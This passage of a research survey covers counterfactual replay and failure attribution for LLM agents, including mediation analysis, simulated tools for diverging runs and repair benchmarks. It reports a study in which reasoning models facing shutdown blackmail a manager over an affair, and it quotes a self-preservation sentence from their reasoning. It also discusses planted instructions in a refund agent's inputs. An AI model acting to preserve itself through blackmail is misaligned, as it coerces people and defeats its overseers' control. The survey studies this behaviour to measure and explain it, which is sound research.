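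The investigator can separate the two routes by running all four combinations of repaired or damaged history with repaired or damaged ledger. The total effect is the difference between the arm where both are repaired and the arm where both are damaged. The mixed arms show how much of the effect passes through each route, but their results need the same caution as those from any unlikely combination.

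Some tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem, have no external environment for the history to contradict. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) used mathematics problems to test the same wrong claim from different speakers. They inserted an error such as $5 \times 16 = 96$ into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In the other arms, they first added an exact copy of the claim as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. The original claim stayed in the model's reasoning, so these arms added a second speaker rather than changing who made the claim.

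The copy raised the rate at which the model openly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. Those figures are for the most effective speaker in each combination, and the effect depended heavily on the speaker. With Llama-3.3-70B on arithmetic, attributing the copy to memory raised the rate by 87 points, compared with only 3 for attributing it to a tool.

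Repetition alone doesn't explain the result. With Qwen2.5-72B, a second copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the correction rate by only 7 points, compared with 53 for the memory entry. The label's wording also mattered. When Chen and colleagues put the copy in a system message but replaced the word "memory" with a meaningless string, the rate rose by 13 points.

The measured effect also depends on the outcome function. Without any copy, the Qwen model openly rejected the wrong claim in 17% of cases but gave the correct final answer in 77%, often because it had recalculated the result without commenting on the mistake. Adding the copy did not significantly change final-answer accuracy in the two models that Chen and colleagues checked, although with 30 problems they could have missed a moderate change. Open correction is therefore probably not the main way these models reach the right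 answer. An auditor who scored only the corrections would greatly overestimate how much the speaker affected the final answer.

### Rewriting an agent's memory of cooperation

In the second experiment, the environment includes another agent. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents running on the same model play up to 500 rounds of a trust game. Most models cooperated less when the agents could see the last 80 rounds before each move than when they could see only the last two. To find out whether the length or the content of the record was responsible, they kept it at 80 rounds but replaced the older rounds with invented ones in which both agents had cooperated.

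| Model | Cooperation with 80 real rounds | 40 real, 40 invented | 2 real, 78 invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 31.6% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 11.6% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 10.6% | 84.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 13.5% | 36.3% |

A long record full of cooperation did not suppress cooperation, so length alone can't be the cause. In a second game, with records of equal length, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 42% of its moves when all the invented rounds were cooperative, but in only 3% when they were a mixture of full cooperation and full defection.

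The increase from 6.9% to 97.4% includes both the invented record's direct effect on an agent's decisions and a mediated effect that passes through its partner's moves. Liu and colleagues renewed the edit before every round while the two agents continued the game. If the invented record made one agent cooperate, its partner would see that in the two real rounds and be more likely to cooperate in return, which would encourage the first agent further. To measure the direct effect on a single decision, an investigator could restore many saved moments, show the agent either the real or the invented older rounds, keep the last two rounds as they were, and record only its next move.

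### When the mediated share exceeds one

The mediated part of an effect is easy to interpret as a share of the total when both routes change the outcome in the same direction, as in the four-step chain, where the share is $0.25/0.50 = 0.5$. The share can be misleading when the routes work in opposite directions, such as when a retrieved document supports a payment but also prompts a later check that blocks it.

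Mahale shows this by changing the chain's outcome to $y = 0.2\,a_1 - 0.8\,a_3$, so that the tool call counteracts the retrieval. The recorded actions are unchanged, so the outcome is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$.

- *Total effect.* With the original draws, step 3 copies step 1. The outcome is −0.6 when step 1 is 1 and 0 when it is 0, so the average is −0.3 and the total effect is +0.30.
- *Direct effect.* With step 3 pinned at 1, the outcome is −0.6 or −0.8. The average is −0.7, so the direct effect is −0.10.
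- *Mediated effect.* This is $0.30 - (-0.10) = +0.40$.

The mediated share is $0.40/0.30 = 4/3$. Whenever the direct effect has the opposite sign to the total,

$$\frac{|\text{mediated}|}{|\text{total}|} = 1 + \frac{|\text{direct}|}{|\text{total}|}$$

which is always more than 1 and has no upper limit. A step that works entirely through later steps has a share of exactly 1. Ranking steps by this share would therefore place a step with two conflicting effects above one whose whole influence is mediated. Statisticians have known about the problem for decades, but Mahale had already registered a plan to rank steps in this way before noticing it.

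A share below 1 can hide the same conflict. If the total effect is 0.10 and the direct effect is 0.15, the mediated effect is −0.05. Without its sign, the mediated share is 0.5, the same as in the original chain, even though the mediated effect here opposes the direct one.

Mahale now calculates a share only if the direct effect has the same sign as the total and is no larger. Mahale also leaves out steps with almost no total effect, because dividing by a number close to zero gives an unstable result. Reducing 4/3 to 1 would be worse than leaving the step out, since a step whose direct and mediated effects oppose each other would look like one whose effect is entirely mediated. An auditor can avoid calculating a share by reporting −0.10 and +0.40 separately, which also shows the developer that removing the later check would reverse the retrieval's effect.

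## What happens when the replay leaves the recorded path

After an edit, an agent may soon do something it did not do in the recorded run. In the refund case, the original agent looked up the order and paid the refund. With the planted instruction deleted, it might first ask the courier when the parcel arrived. The log does not contain the courier's answer because the original agent never asked, and restoring the exact state from before the edit would not supply it.

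Runs can leave the recorded path quickly even without an edit. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-ran customer-service tasks on a hosted model, 52 of 56 model calls came after the new run had diverged from the old one, which left about one comparable call per run.

### Answering a call that the log does not contain

The easiest option is to keep using stored answers. This works while the agent makes the same calls in the same order, but after that a stored answer can be out of date. *TVCACHE* (Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026), which stores tool results to speed up the training of agents, gives the example of a coding agent that reads a file, changes it and reads it again. Software that looked up answers by command alone would return the file's old contents the second time. Likewise, a refund agent that issued a refund and then checked the order would see it as not yet refunded, and might issue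 the refund again.

Kumar and colleagues reuse a stored result only if the agent's tool calls up to that point are identical to the recorded ones. Otherwise, their software copies an environment saved at the last point where the sequences matched and runs the remaining calls in the copy. Under this rule, the stored answers in the refund case stay valid until the agent makes its first new call. If that call changes nothing, as with the question to the courier, the answers stored for later calls remain usable, but the new call still needs an answer.

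Some software returns an error instead. In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulator from recorded calls to 993 real tools to train agents without using the live services. They tested a small model at 16 stages of training. Of its 124,765 calls, 51.5% received a stored answer, 13.8% received one that an LLM had adapted from similar stored answers, and 34.7% received an error. In runs that solved the task, 13.8% of calls differed substantially from the stored ones, compared with 66.8% in runs that failed. Lu and colleagues infer that most of the errors were responses to mistaken calls. But an error can also make a run fail, so we can't tell from these figures how many valid approaches the simulator blocked.

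In a counterfactual replay, such errors will usually affect one arm more than the other. Suppose deleting the planted instruction leaves the agent just as willing to refund a late parcel, but makes it check the date with the courier first. The log has no stored answer for that check, so the courier tool returns an error, the agent passes the case to a colleague, and the refund rate falls. The fall looks like an effect of the instruction, but the replay software caused it. A placebo replay won't reveal the problem, because the placebo arm mostly stays on the recorded path, where stored answers exist. Auditors should therefore report, for each arm, how many calls the log answered and what happened to the rest.

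Stopping the run avoids false answers but leaves some outcomes unknown. *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark for finding the step at which an agent failed, contains 12,326 failed runs. Each was made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the benchmark uses stored observations to rebuild the run up to that point, and a guard aborts the replay if an exception occurs. Stored observations are suitable here because the agent's actions before the error are the same as in the recording. Some other methods have the agent generate the whole run again, which could also change the part before the error.

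Discarding aborted runs does little harm when an auditor is collecting examples of failure, but it can distort an estimate of a rate. Suppose that of 100 edited replays, 20 end in a refund, 50 end without one and 30 stop early. Leaving out the 30 gives a refund rate of 29%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 50%, depending on how the stopped runs would have ended. If the agent issues a refund in 80% of unedited replays, the auditor can still conclude that the edit lowered the rate by at least 30 percentage points, apart from sampling error.

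An LLM can also simulate the tool. When an agent makes an unrecorded call in *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a benchmark for travel-planning agents, the software finds the eight most similar stored calls and has an LLM write a plausible answer in the same format. That answer can be wrong. If all the similar orders in the log arrived late, the LLM will probably make the new one late too, which favours a refund. Its answers may also contradict each other unless it keeps track of what the agent has already changed. The benchmark keeps invented answers separate from real ones and logs every missing call so researchers can get the real answers later. An auditor could also test the simulator beforehand by hiding some recorded answers and comparing them with the ones it invents.

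The best option is a working environment that the investigator can restore. In the simulated shop that Canale and Soulis use, the state of the shop and the details of the call determine every tool result, so a call nobody has made before still has a correct answer. Before each edit, their software re-executes the recorded actions and checks that every observation matches the original exactly. But someone has to build such an environment, and a simulated shop with 15 tools leaves out much of what a real one contains. For real services, *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) recommends isolation or a reproducible emulator.

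### The same problem in driving simulation

Developers of self-driving cars met this problem years earlier. They record real traffic, then run a new version of the driving software in the recording while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) point out in *SimNet* that if the simulated car brakes slightly earlier than the original did, the car behind may drive into it, whereas a real driver would have slowed down.

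The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 hours of traffic to make the other vehicles react. This made the simulation less accurate when the car followed its original route. After five seconds, the simulated vehicles were on average three metres from the real vehicles' positions, which the recording reproduced exactly. But when the researchers placed a stationary car in front of a moving one, the moving car avoided a collision in 97% of scenes, compared with none when the recording was replayed.

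Recorded traffic can hide real faults as well as produce false ones. Bergamini and colleagues found that one planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, had wrongly learned to use other cars' movements as a signal for its own. Such a planner might wait at a junction until the other cars move off. In a recording they always move off when they originally did, so the planner seems to drive normally. A recorded customer can hide an LLM agent's faults in the same way. If the original customer gave an order number in the second message, the replay will include it even if the edited agent fails to ask for it.

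Reactive traffic has drawbacks too. *DriveMLP* (2026) deliberately trains a planner on traffic that does not react to it, using the human driver's recorded path as a reference. If the other vehicles reacted to the planner, the human's path might no longer be a sensible response to their positions. This is a good reason to use recordings when the car departs only slightly from the original path, but the reference becomes less relevant as the car moves further away.

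Many simulators combine reactive and recorded traffic. In *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), vehicles follow a rule that adjusts their speed to the traffic ahead, which reduces false collisions. Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements because their behaviour is harder to model. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) finds that training with a mixture of reactive and recorded traffic gives the most robust results on collisions.

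Even a realistic reaction can distort the replay if the simulator presents it badly. *RECAST* (2026) put the same planner into the same traffic situations and changed only how the simulator drew the other cars. The outcomes differed, so a drawing error could be mistaken for a fault in the planner. Similarly, an LLM agent may behave differently if a simulated tool phrases its results differently from the real one.

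### Why outcomes compare more safely than steps

After two runs diverge, events with the same step number no longer correspond. In the recorded run, the agent calls the refund tool at step 3. In an edited run, it might ask the courier at step 2, question the customer at step 3 and call the refund tool at step 5. An auditor who compared the two runs at step 3 would conclude that the edit prevented the refund, when it only delayed it.

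Matching steps by tool name works for this example but not for one in which the agent pays in two instalments. Matching by meaning requires deciding how similar two steps have to be. Liu and Li note in their survey that agents can reach the same goal through different sequences of actions, so some steps may have no counterpart.

An outcome function avoids the problem because it scores each run separately, so nobody has to match the later steps. *Before the Fall*, for example, compares an agent's probability of failure when it continues from partway through a recorded run with its probability of failure when it starts from the beginning. This shows whether the agent was already more likely to fail by that point.

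Canale and Soulis show that the choice of measure can affect conclusions. They asked 13 models to choose a step in each failed run and correct it. GPT-6 Astra ranked first and Grok 4.7 third on how often a model chose the step that most of the others chose. Grok ranked first and Astra eighth on how much the corrections raised the success rate above the placebo. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.43. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since no two models differed significantly on the second score after adjustment for multiple comparisons.

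Outcomes discard information, as the tool-failure experiment showed when the final grades matched despite different failures along the way. The remedy is often a better outcome function. An auditor can score whether the agent checked the delivery date at any time before paying, which does not depend on the step number. Bogdan and colleagues use this approach to measure how one sentence $S_i$ in a model's reasoning affects a later sentence $S_k$:

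$$P(\text{a sentence like } S_k \text{ appears} \mid S_i \text{ kept}) - P(\text{a sentence like } S_k \text{ appears} \mid S_i \text{ replaced})$$

The similar sentence can appear anywhere after the edit. The method measures similarity using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Two sentences count as alike if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above 0.8 (the maximum is 1). A different threshold could change the measured effects, so the method still depends on a judgement about what counts as the same thought.

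### When the agent returns to the recorded path

Runs can also converge again after an edit. As in the blackmail experiment, an agent may restate a deleted thought in other words, or it may recalculate a wrong figure that the investigator inserted. The measured effect of the edit is then close to zero. That result is correct for a developer who plans to delete such thoughts once and let the agent continue, but it doesn't show whether the agent would make the same decision without the thought.

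Macar and colleagues designed their blackmail experiment, published in October 2025, to separate these questions. The model plays an email assistant at a company that will shut it down at five o'clock. The emails reveal that the manager in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. For each of four open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, the researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail and ran 100 continuations from every sentence. Another LLM sorted the final responses into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

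The researchers measured how persistently each idea returned, which they call its resilience. The software resamples from the chosen sentence and searches the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the match is close enough, the software adds one to the score and resamples again from the matching sentence. It stops when it finds no close match or reaches a preset limit. Suppose the original sentence is a plan to threaten the manager. If the plan returns in other words after the first two resamplings but not after the third, its resilience is 2.

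Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience in all four models. They typically disappeared after about one to four rounds. Planning sentences were harder to remove.

To measure importance, Macar and colleagues compare the distribution of responses with and without a sentence, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

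$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The earlier measure, which Bogdan and colleagues introduced in *Thought Anchors*, requires only that the replacement $T_i$ differ in meaning from the original sentence $S_i$:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\big\|\, p(A)\,\big]$$

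Here $A$ is the response when the sentence stays and $A'$ the response after resampling. The new measure requires the content to stay absent for the rest of the reasoning:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i) \,\big\|\, p(A)\,\big]$$

Planning sentences stood out on the new measure, but self-preservation sentences scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. A change in a yes-or-no rate from 50% to between 52% and 54% gives a divergence of about that size.

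These values are surprisingly low. If two sets of 100 continuations had the same true blackmail rate of 50%, chance alone would produce an average divergence of about 0.01 between them. The most likely explanation is that, at many of these points, nearly all the continuations ended in the same type of response with or without the sentence. No sentence could have had much effect at such a point, so the low scores may partly reflect where self-preservation sentences tend to occur in the reasoning. But Macar and colleagues also inserted such sentences at various other points and again found effects close to zero, which supports their conclusion that the sentences contribute little.

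Keeping only replays in which the deleted content never returns also favours short continuations, because a longer text has more chances to include a similar sentence. If replays in which the model refuses to blackmail tend to be shorter, the remaining sample will contain too many refusals, whatever effect the deleted sentence had. This adds to the selection problem described earlier, that replays without a plan are mostly those in which the model chose something else. Comparing continuations of similar length would remove part of the bias.

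### Edits the agent would never have made

The effect of an edit can also depend on whether the new text fits the surrounding text. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if not. To compare the two, they inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, at the five most important positions in each piece of reasoning.

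The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from another model's reasoning or a different run of the same model. For the on-policy edits, the researchers had the model write candidate sentences at the chosen position and used embeddings to select those with the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences changed the blackmail rate very little, while the on-policy sentences had much larger effects, and some types eliminated blackmail. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions and in a second scenario, in which the model could expose someone's misconduct.

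The researchers also classified what happened in the text immediately after each insertion. These are the results for blackmail.

| Source of the inserted sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled at that position | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

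Macar and colleagues argue that off-policy edits understate the influence of reasoning. An inserted sentence that doesn't follow from the text before it has the same drawback as a pinned action that no longer fits, and the model may ignore or correct it. In the refund case, inserting "Actually, I'm not sure about this" into a confident calculation could have little effect, even if doubts the agent raises itself often stop it from paying.

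The table supports this only in part. The model ignored off-policy sentences more than twice as often as resampled ones, but it changed its plan almost as often after off-policy sentences as after resampled ones. Since the blackmail rate hardly changed, the model must often have returned to blackmail later or switched from one blackmail plan to another. Neither explains why the resampled sentences had more lasting effects.

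Another explanation is that selecting resampled sentences for one property also selects others. The model does not know who wrote a sentence. If a handwritten sentence and a resampled one had the same words at the same position, the model would continue from them in the same way. Any difference in their effects therefore has to come from differences in wording and content. With resampled sentences, the average outcome is

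$$\sum_w P(w \mid \text{context},\ w \text{ expresses doubt})\ E[Y \mid \text{context},\ w]$$

where $w$ is a sentence the model might write and $Y$ is 1 if the run ends in blackmail. The effect of each sentence is genuine, because everything the model writes afterwards depends on the same context plus that sentence. But the average covers everything the selected sentences contain, including things unrelated to doubt.

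Suppose the model blackmails the manager in 75% of ordinary continuations. Of the resampled sentences selected for expressing doubt, 60% resemble "I'm not sure, because threatening him would be illegal", and blackmail follows these 10% of the time. The other 40% express only uncertainty, and blackmail follows them 70% of the time. The overall blackmail rate after the selected sentences is 34%, so resampled doubt seems to lower the rate by 41 percentage points. A handwritten "I'm not sure" lowers it by only 5. Both figures are correct, but nearly all of the larger effect comes from the sentences that mention the law. Selecting by embeddings makes this kind of mixture likely, because sentences with similar embeddings can still differ in their details.

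To check for this, an investigator could ask people to rate how specific each sentence is and whether it already contains a decision, without telling them its source. The investigator could then compare handwritten and resampled sentences with similar ratings to see how much of the gap remains.

The right kind of edit also depends on the question. On-policy edits are better for finding out how the agent's own doubts affect its behaviour. A developer who wants to insert a fixed warning into every run needs to know the effect of that exact warning, so it is useful to find that a handwritten sentence has no effect. If an agent never doubts its refunds, resampling won't produce a doubtful sentence, so the investigator has to write one. An investigator with access to the model's probabilities can write several versions and use the one the model was most likely to have produced at that point.

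## Whether a repair that works identifies the cause

Developers who edit a failed run are usually looking for a change that makes it succeed. Finding such a change at step $k$ doesn't show that step $k$ caused the failure. In an example from Canale and Soulis, an agent in a simulated shop skips the refund policy at step 5 and refunds the wrong amount at step 40. Either reading the policy at step 5 or entering the right amount at step 40 can repair the run.

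It would be safe to conclude that a successful repair identifies the cause if the agent was bound to fail again without the change, the change only removed an error, and no change at another step would have worked. These assumptions are often false.

### Success on a second try

An agent that failed once may succeed on the next attempt without any help. *Repair or Resample?* measures how often this happens in 536 failed runs by teams of agents doing web tasks at temperature 0. Restarting the whole task up to three times produced an accepted answer for 6.90% of the failures. Asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer, or adding a critic, did no better (4.29% and 3.73%). Repeating 54 successful runs three times each produced 85 failures in 162 attempts.

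Agents can reach an accepted answer without overcoming the original problem. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agents failed because they couldn't extract the weather records from the web pages. On a rerun they still had no records, but they guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and the benchmark accepted it.

A diagnosis can get credit for successes that a plain retry would also have produced. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a model retried 1,068 failed derivations. It recovered 18.5% with a diagnosis of the error in its prompt and 15.1% without one, so the diagnosis added only about 3.4 percentage points. One reason for the small gain is that many of the failures had no local fault to repair. Only a third contained a false equation that the researchers could locate, and in half of those the false equation was the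 first step.

*Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026) compares repairs to suspicious lines with two controls on 177 faulty programs. Tests were used to identify the most suspicious lines of each program. A model then rewrote either those lines, an equal number of lines elsewhere (the first control), or the whole program from scratch (the second), with 16 attempts at each. Editing the suspicious lines fixed eleven programs that editing other lines did not, while the reverse was true of one program. This suggests that the location matters, although the difference was not significant for any single model. Starting from scratch did much better than either kind of edit. It fixed 40 programs that editing the suspicious lines did not, and missed only three that such edits fixed, partly because the model often replaced deleted lines with the same lines, word for word.

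### Corrections that add something

Editing a step can make a run succeed even if nothing was wrong with that step, just as a painkiller can end a headache that was not caused by a lack of painkillers. In the case of the planted instruction, an investigator could replace the order lookup at $a_1$ with a call that hands the case to a human colleague. The agent would then not pay the refund, although looking up the order was not a mistake.

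Many corrections also give the agent new information. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examines coding agents that made a false claim in their reasoning and later submitted a faulty patch. To test whether the claim caused the faulty patch, the researchers replayed each run to just before the submission, sent a message correcting the claim, and asked the agent to revise its patch. They intervened this late because an agent restarted at the original mistake might write a completely different patch, which they could not compare with the first.

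If the revised patch passes the tests, the correct information was enough to repair it. But the message correcting the false claim also tells the agent that something is wrong and where to look, which might help even an agent that had never made the claim. Asking the agent to check its patch without mentioning the claim would show how much of the improvement came from the correction itself.

The more information an edit adds, the more steps it will work at. An edit that contains the complete answer would work anywhere in the run, so its success would not show where the agent went wrong.

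### Four ways to test a suspected step

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction is enough to make the run succeed. To find it, a model reads the failed run together with the correct solution, then goes through the steps in order and proposes a small correction at each one. The agents continue from each correction, and the search stops at the first success. The correction is not supposed to reveal the complete solution, but a model that has seen the solution may still give hints, and a helpful hint makes the search more likely to stop too early.

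A chance recovery has the same effect, because the published procedure replays each correction only once. If the agents recover by chance in 10% of replays and the real error is at the eleventh step, the search will stop before reaching it in about 65% of cases ($1 - 0.9^{10}$).

Zhang and colleagues also create failures by inserting an error into a successful run. If the run then fails, they label the altered step as decisive. This method needs a control too, because more than half of the successful runs in *Repair or Resample?* failed when repeated without any inserted error. Even so, a model with eight billion parameters, trained on the resulting collection of over 2,000 labelled failures, identified failures in the Who&When benchmark up to 18.18% more accurately than much larger models. Its feedback improved existing teams of agents by 4.8% to 14.2%.

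*CausalFlow* proposes $K$ replacements for a step and gives the step a score of 1 if any of them succeeds:

$$\text{score}(k) = \max_{j = 1, \dots, K} Y\big(\text{run with } a_k \text{ replaced by proposal } j\big)$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the run succeeds. If each useless replacement succeeds by chance with probability $r$, the step gets a score of 1 with probability $1 - (1-r)^K$, which rises with $K$. With $K = 3$, as in the experiments, and $r = 0.1$, a run of eight harmless steps would have a 92% chance of containing at least one with a score of 1.

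The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) on four benchmarks. On three of them, a model predicted whether the edited run would succeed and the software never executed it, so $r$ also includes the predictor's false positives. On the fourth, a set of programming tasks, the method repaired 41.2% of failures, while having the model criticise and rewrite its own answer repaired 80.3%, with larger edits. On school arithmetic, putting the steps in an editable format had lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%, and the repairs only restored it to 88.1%.

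*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each diagnosis as a hypothesis. The software divides a failed run into the successive plans that the agents tried, guesses what went wrong in each, and edits the coordinating agent's plan or instructions. It then replays each edit three times. The hypothesis counts as validated if at least two replays succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the edit in at least two replays but make little progress. Most other cases are inconclusive.

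Edited replays succeeded 18% of the time on the harder web tasks, 28% on easier ones and 49% on mathematics problems. On the harder tasks, about 16% of hypotheses were validated and about 60% were inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the edit. One edit told a browsing agent to go to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for doing so. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, edits repaired three cases that had been inconclusive.

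The table shows how often a useless edit would pass each of these tests at different rates of chance recovery. The last rate, 27.7%, is the one Canale and Soulis measured with placebo replays.

| Test | 5% recover by chance | 10% | 27.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replay succeeds (AgenTracer) | 5% | 10% | 28% |
| Any of three succeeds (*CausalFlow*) | 14% | 27% | 62% |
| At least two of three succeed (DoVer) | 1% | 3% | 19% |

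DoVer's rule is the strictest, but its share of validated hypotheses is still hard to interpret without knowing how often the same runs recover when replayed without the edit. Ma and colleagues found that two methods of self-criticism repaired none of 26 failures, but those methods started from the end of the run. The result therefore does not show how often the agents would have recovered if replayed from the point of the edit without it.

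*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to improve the diagnosis. A model names a suspected step and writes a patch for it, and the software replays the run with the patch. If the patched run succeeds, the model compares the two runs and reconsiders which step was at fault. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the patch is a repair message inserted into the recorded conversation, and the experiments include placebo and wrong-step controls. A wrong-step control can show whether the patch's location matters. On all four benchmarks tested, REFLECT located errors more accurately than other methods using the same diagnosing model.

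Ma and colleagues found reasons to doubt such accuracy scores. They reviewed 29 failures in Who&When and considered the labelled step uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In five, one agent gave a poor instruction and another carried it out badly. Seven had no clear error at the labelled step. A benchmark with one correct answer per run would penalise a model for finding a different repair that works equally well.

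### ReplayRCA: subtracting the placebo

Canale and Soulis published ReplayRCA, a benchmark that scores a diagnosis by its results instead of a label, in October 2026. The diagnosing model reads a complete failed run and learns that it failed, but not why. It chooses one step and one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, checks the restoration byte for byte, executes the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. The score for replacing action $a_k$ with $a'$ is

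$$\hat\rho(k, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(k, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(k, a_k)$$

The second term is the placebo replay from the same step. To stop the diagnosing model from sending instructions to the agent, the software deletes explanations from the replacement action and shortens other text. But the action can still contain part of the answer, such as the correct refund amount.

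Thirteen models diagnosed 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. The ranking is mostly uncertain, since no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, at which Haiku scored 15.2 points more.

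Accounting for the placebo changed how some models ranked. Runs succeeded more often after GPT-6 Luna's corrections (48.7%) than after Claude Opus 5.5's (45.5%). But with the placebo, 11.6% of replays from the steps Luna chose also succeeded, compared with 2.6% from the steps Opus chose. Subtracting these rates gives Opus the higher score, +42.9 against Luna's +37.1.

In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its final email was missing or incomplete. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, after which four or five of the five replays succeeded. Two other models made the agent look up another order at step 34, after which three of five replays succeeded, compared with none for the placebo. Five replays are too few to establish that the earlier repair works, since chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six.

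A failed repair doesn't rule out a step as a cause either, because another mistake may be enough to make the run fail. In 13 of the runs, the final state was wrong in at least three ways, and the models' corrections raised the success rate by an average of only 13 points. In the 12 runs where the only problems were a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email, they raised it by an average of 74 points. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

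### The last-step shortcut

A diagnosis can also match the label while ignoring what happened in the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied failed runs on τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. In three sets of runs, a rule that always named the last step matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. On the hand-crafted part of Who&When, the same rule matched the label only 12% of the time.

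The rule worked so well because most of the τ-bench agents had given up, typically by passing the customer to a human before finishing the task. No action had made success impossible, so the labels marked the point where the agent gave up, usually at or near the end. When Naagarajan and Streif told one judging model about this convention, its agreement with the labels in one set rose from 41% to 85%. Most of its apparent errors in that set had come from using a different definition of "decisive".

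Naagarajan and Streif also used replay to look for steps that made success impossible. After each change the agent made to the database, their software checked whether the correct actions could still produce the required result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained a change that ruled this out. In those failures, guessing that the last step was responsible did little better than chance.

Canale and Soulis tested the shortcut of always editing the last step by making GPT-6.1 Sol do so in every run. The model could still choose any replacement action, but it scored +28.1, which is 17.1 points lower than the +45.2 it scored when it also chose which step to edit. A score of +28.1 is still a large effect, so a late correction can often rescue a run. When models chose the last step themselves, 90% of the replays succeeded, mostly because a single action was missing at the end. Adding that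 action would work whatever had led the agent to leave it out.

### Diagnosing afterwards and intervening in time

A model that repairs a failed run already knows that the run failed. Canale and Soulis therefore also had five models supervise the same 62 failures as if they were happening live, mixed with 25 successful runs. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let the agent proceed or replace the action. It could intervene only once per run and did not know how the run would end. Each intervention carried a five-point penalty, to discourage needless ones.

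Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did best, with net scores of +29.1 and +27.5, too close to separate. GPT-6.1 Sol did worst, although it was among the better models at diagnosing failures afterwards. On the 62 failures, excluding the penalty for intervening, it scored +45.2 when diagnosing afterwards and +30.6 as a supervisor, a significant difference of 14.5 points. Canale and Soulis detected no difference for the other three models that did both tasks.

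Sol's live interventions came earlier than those of the other supervisors, and 81% of them made the agent read something, compared with 41% to 48% for the others. An agent that reads the right document early can still make the same mistake later. When diagnosing afterwards, Sol tended to correct the mistake directly. The restriction to irreversible actions probably doesn't explain the gap, since Sol had chosen such actions in 90% of its later diagnoses anyway.

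Hindsight matters when people use a replay to assign responsibility. A successful repair may show that a different action at step 40 would have prevented a loss, but the person or model that found the repair already knew about the loss. Finding out whether a supervisor could reasonably have intervened at the time requires a separate test that hides the outcome.

### Failures that do not repeat

ReplayRCA includes only stable failures. Canale and Soulis kept a failure if the agent failed the same task in at least two of three attempts and at most one of five placebo replays from the first irreversible action succeeded. Of 124 failures that had ended normally, 78 met the first condition and 62 met both. Excluding unstable failures makes repairs easier to measure, because if an agent already succeeds in 80% of placebo replays, even a perfect correction can add only 20 percentage points.

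The selection leaves out failures that happen mainly by chance, and these may become more common as agents improve. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, a stronger agent than most they used. In 210 attempts at late-delivery tasks, it produced only three failures that passed the first test. None passed the second, because the agent succeeded in 60% to 80% of the placebo replays. In *Before the Fall*, seven of 25 natural failures were unstable. In another five, the agent was likely to fail from the start, so no later step was a good candidate for the cause.

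The score of +51.3 points was therefore measured on repeatable failures by fairly small models, two-thirds of them by a single model. It is weak evidence about an agent that makes a harmful payment once in 200 conversations, because nearly every replay from the start would end well, with or without a correction. An investigator would learn more by resampling the failed run step by step, which doesn't require a proposed repair.

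### What a working repair does show

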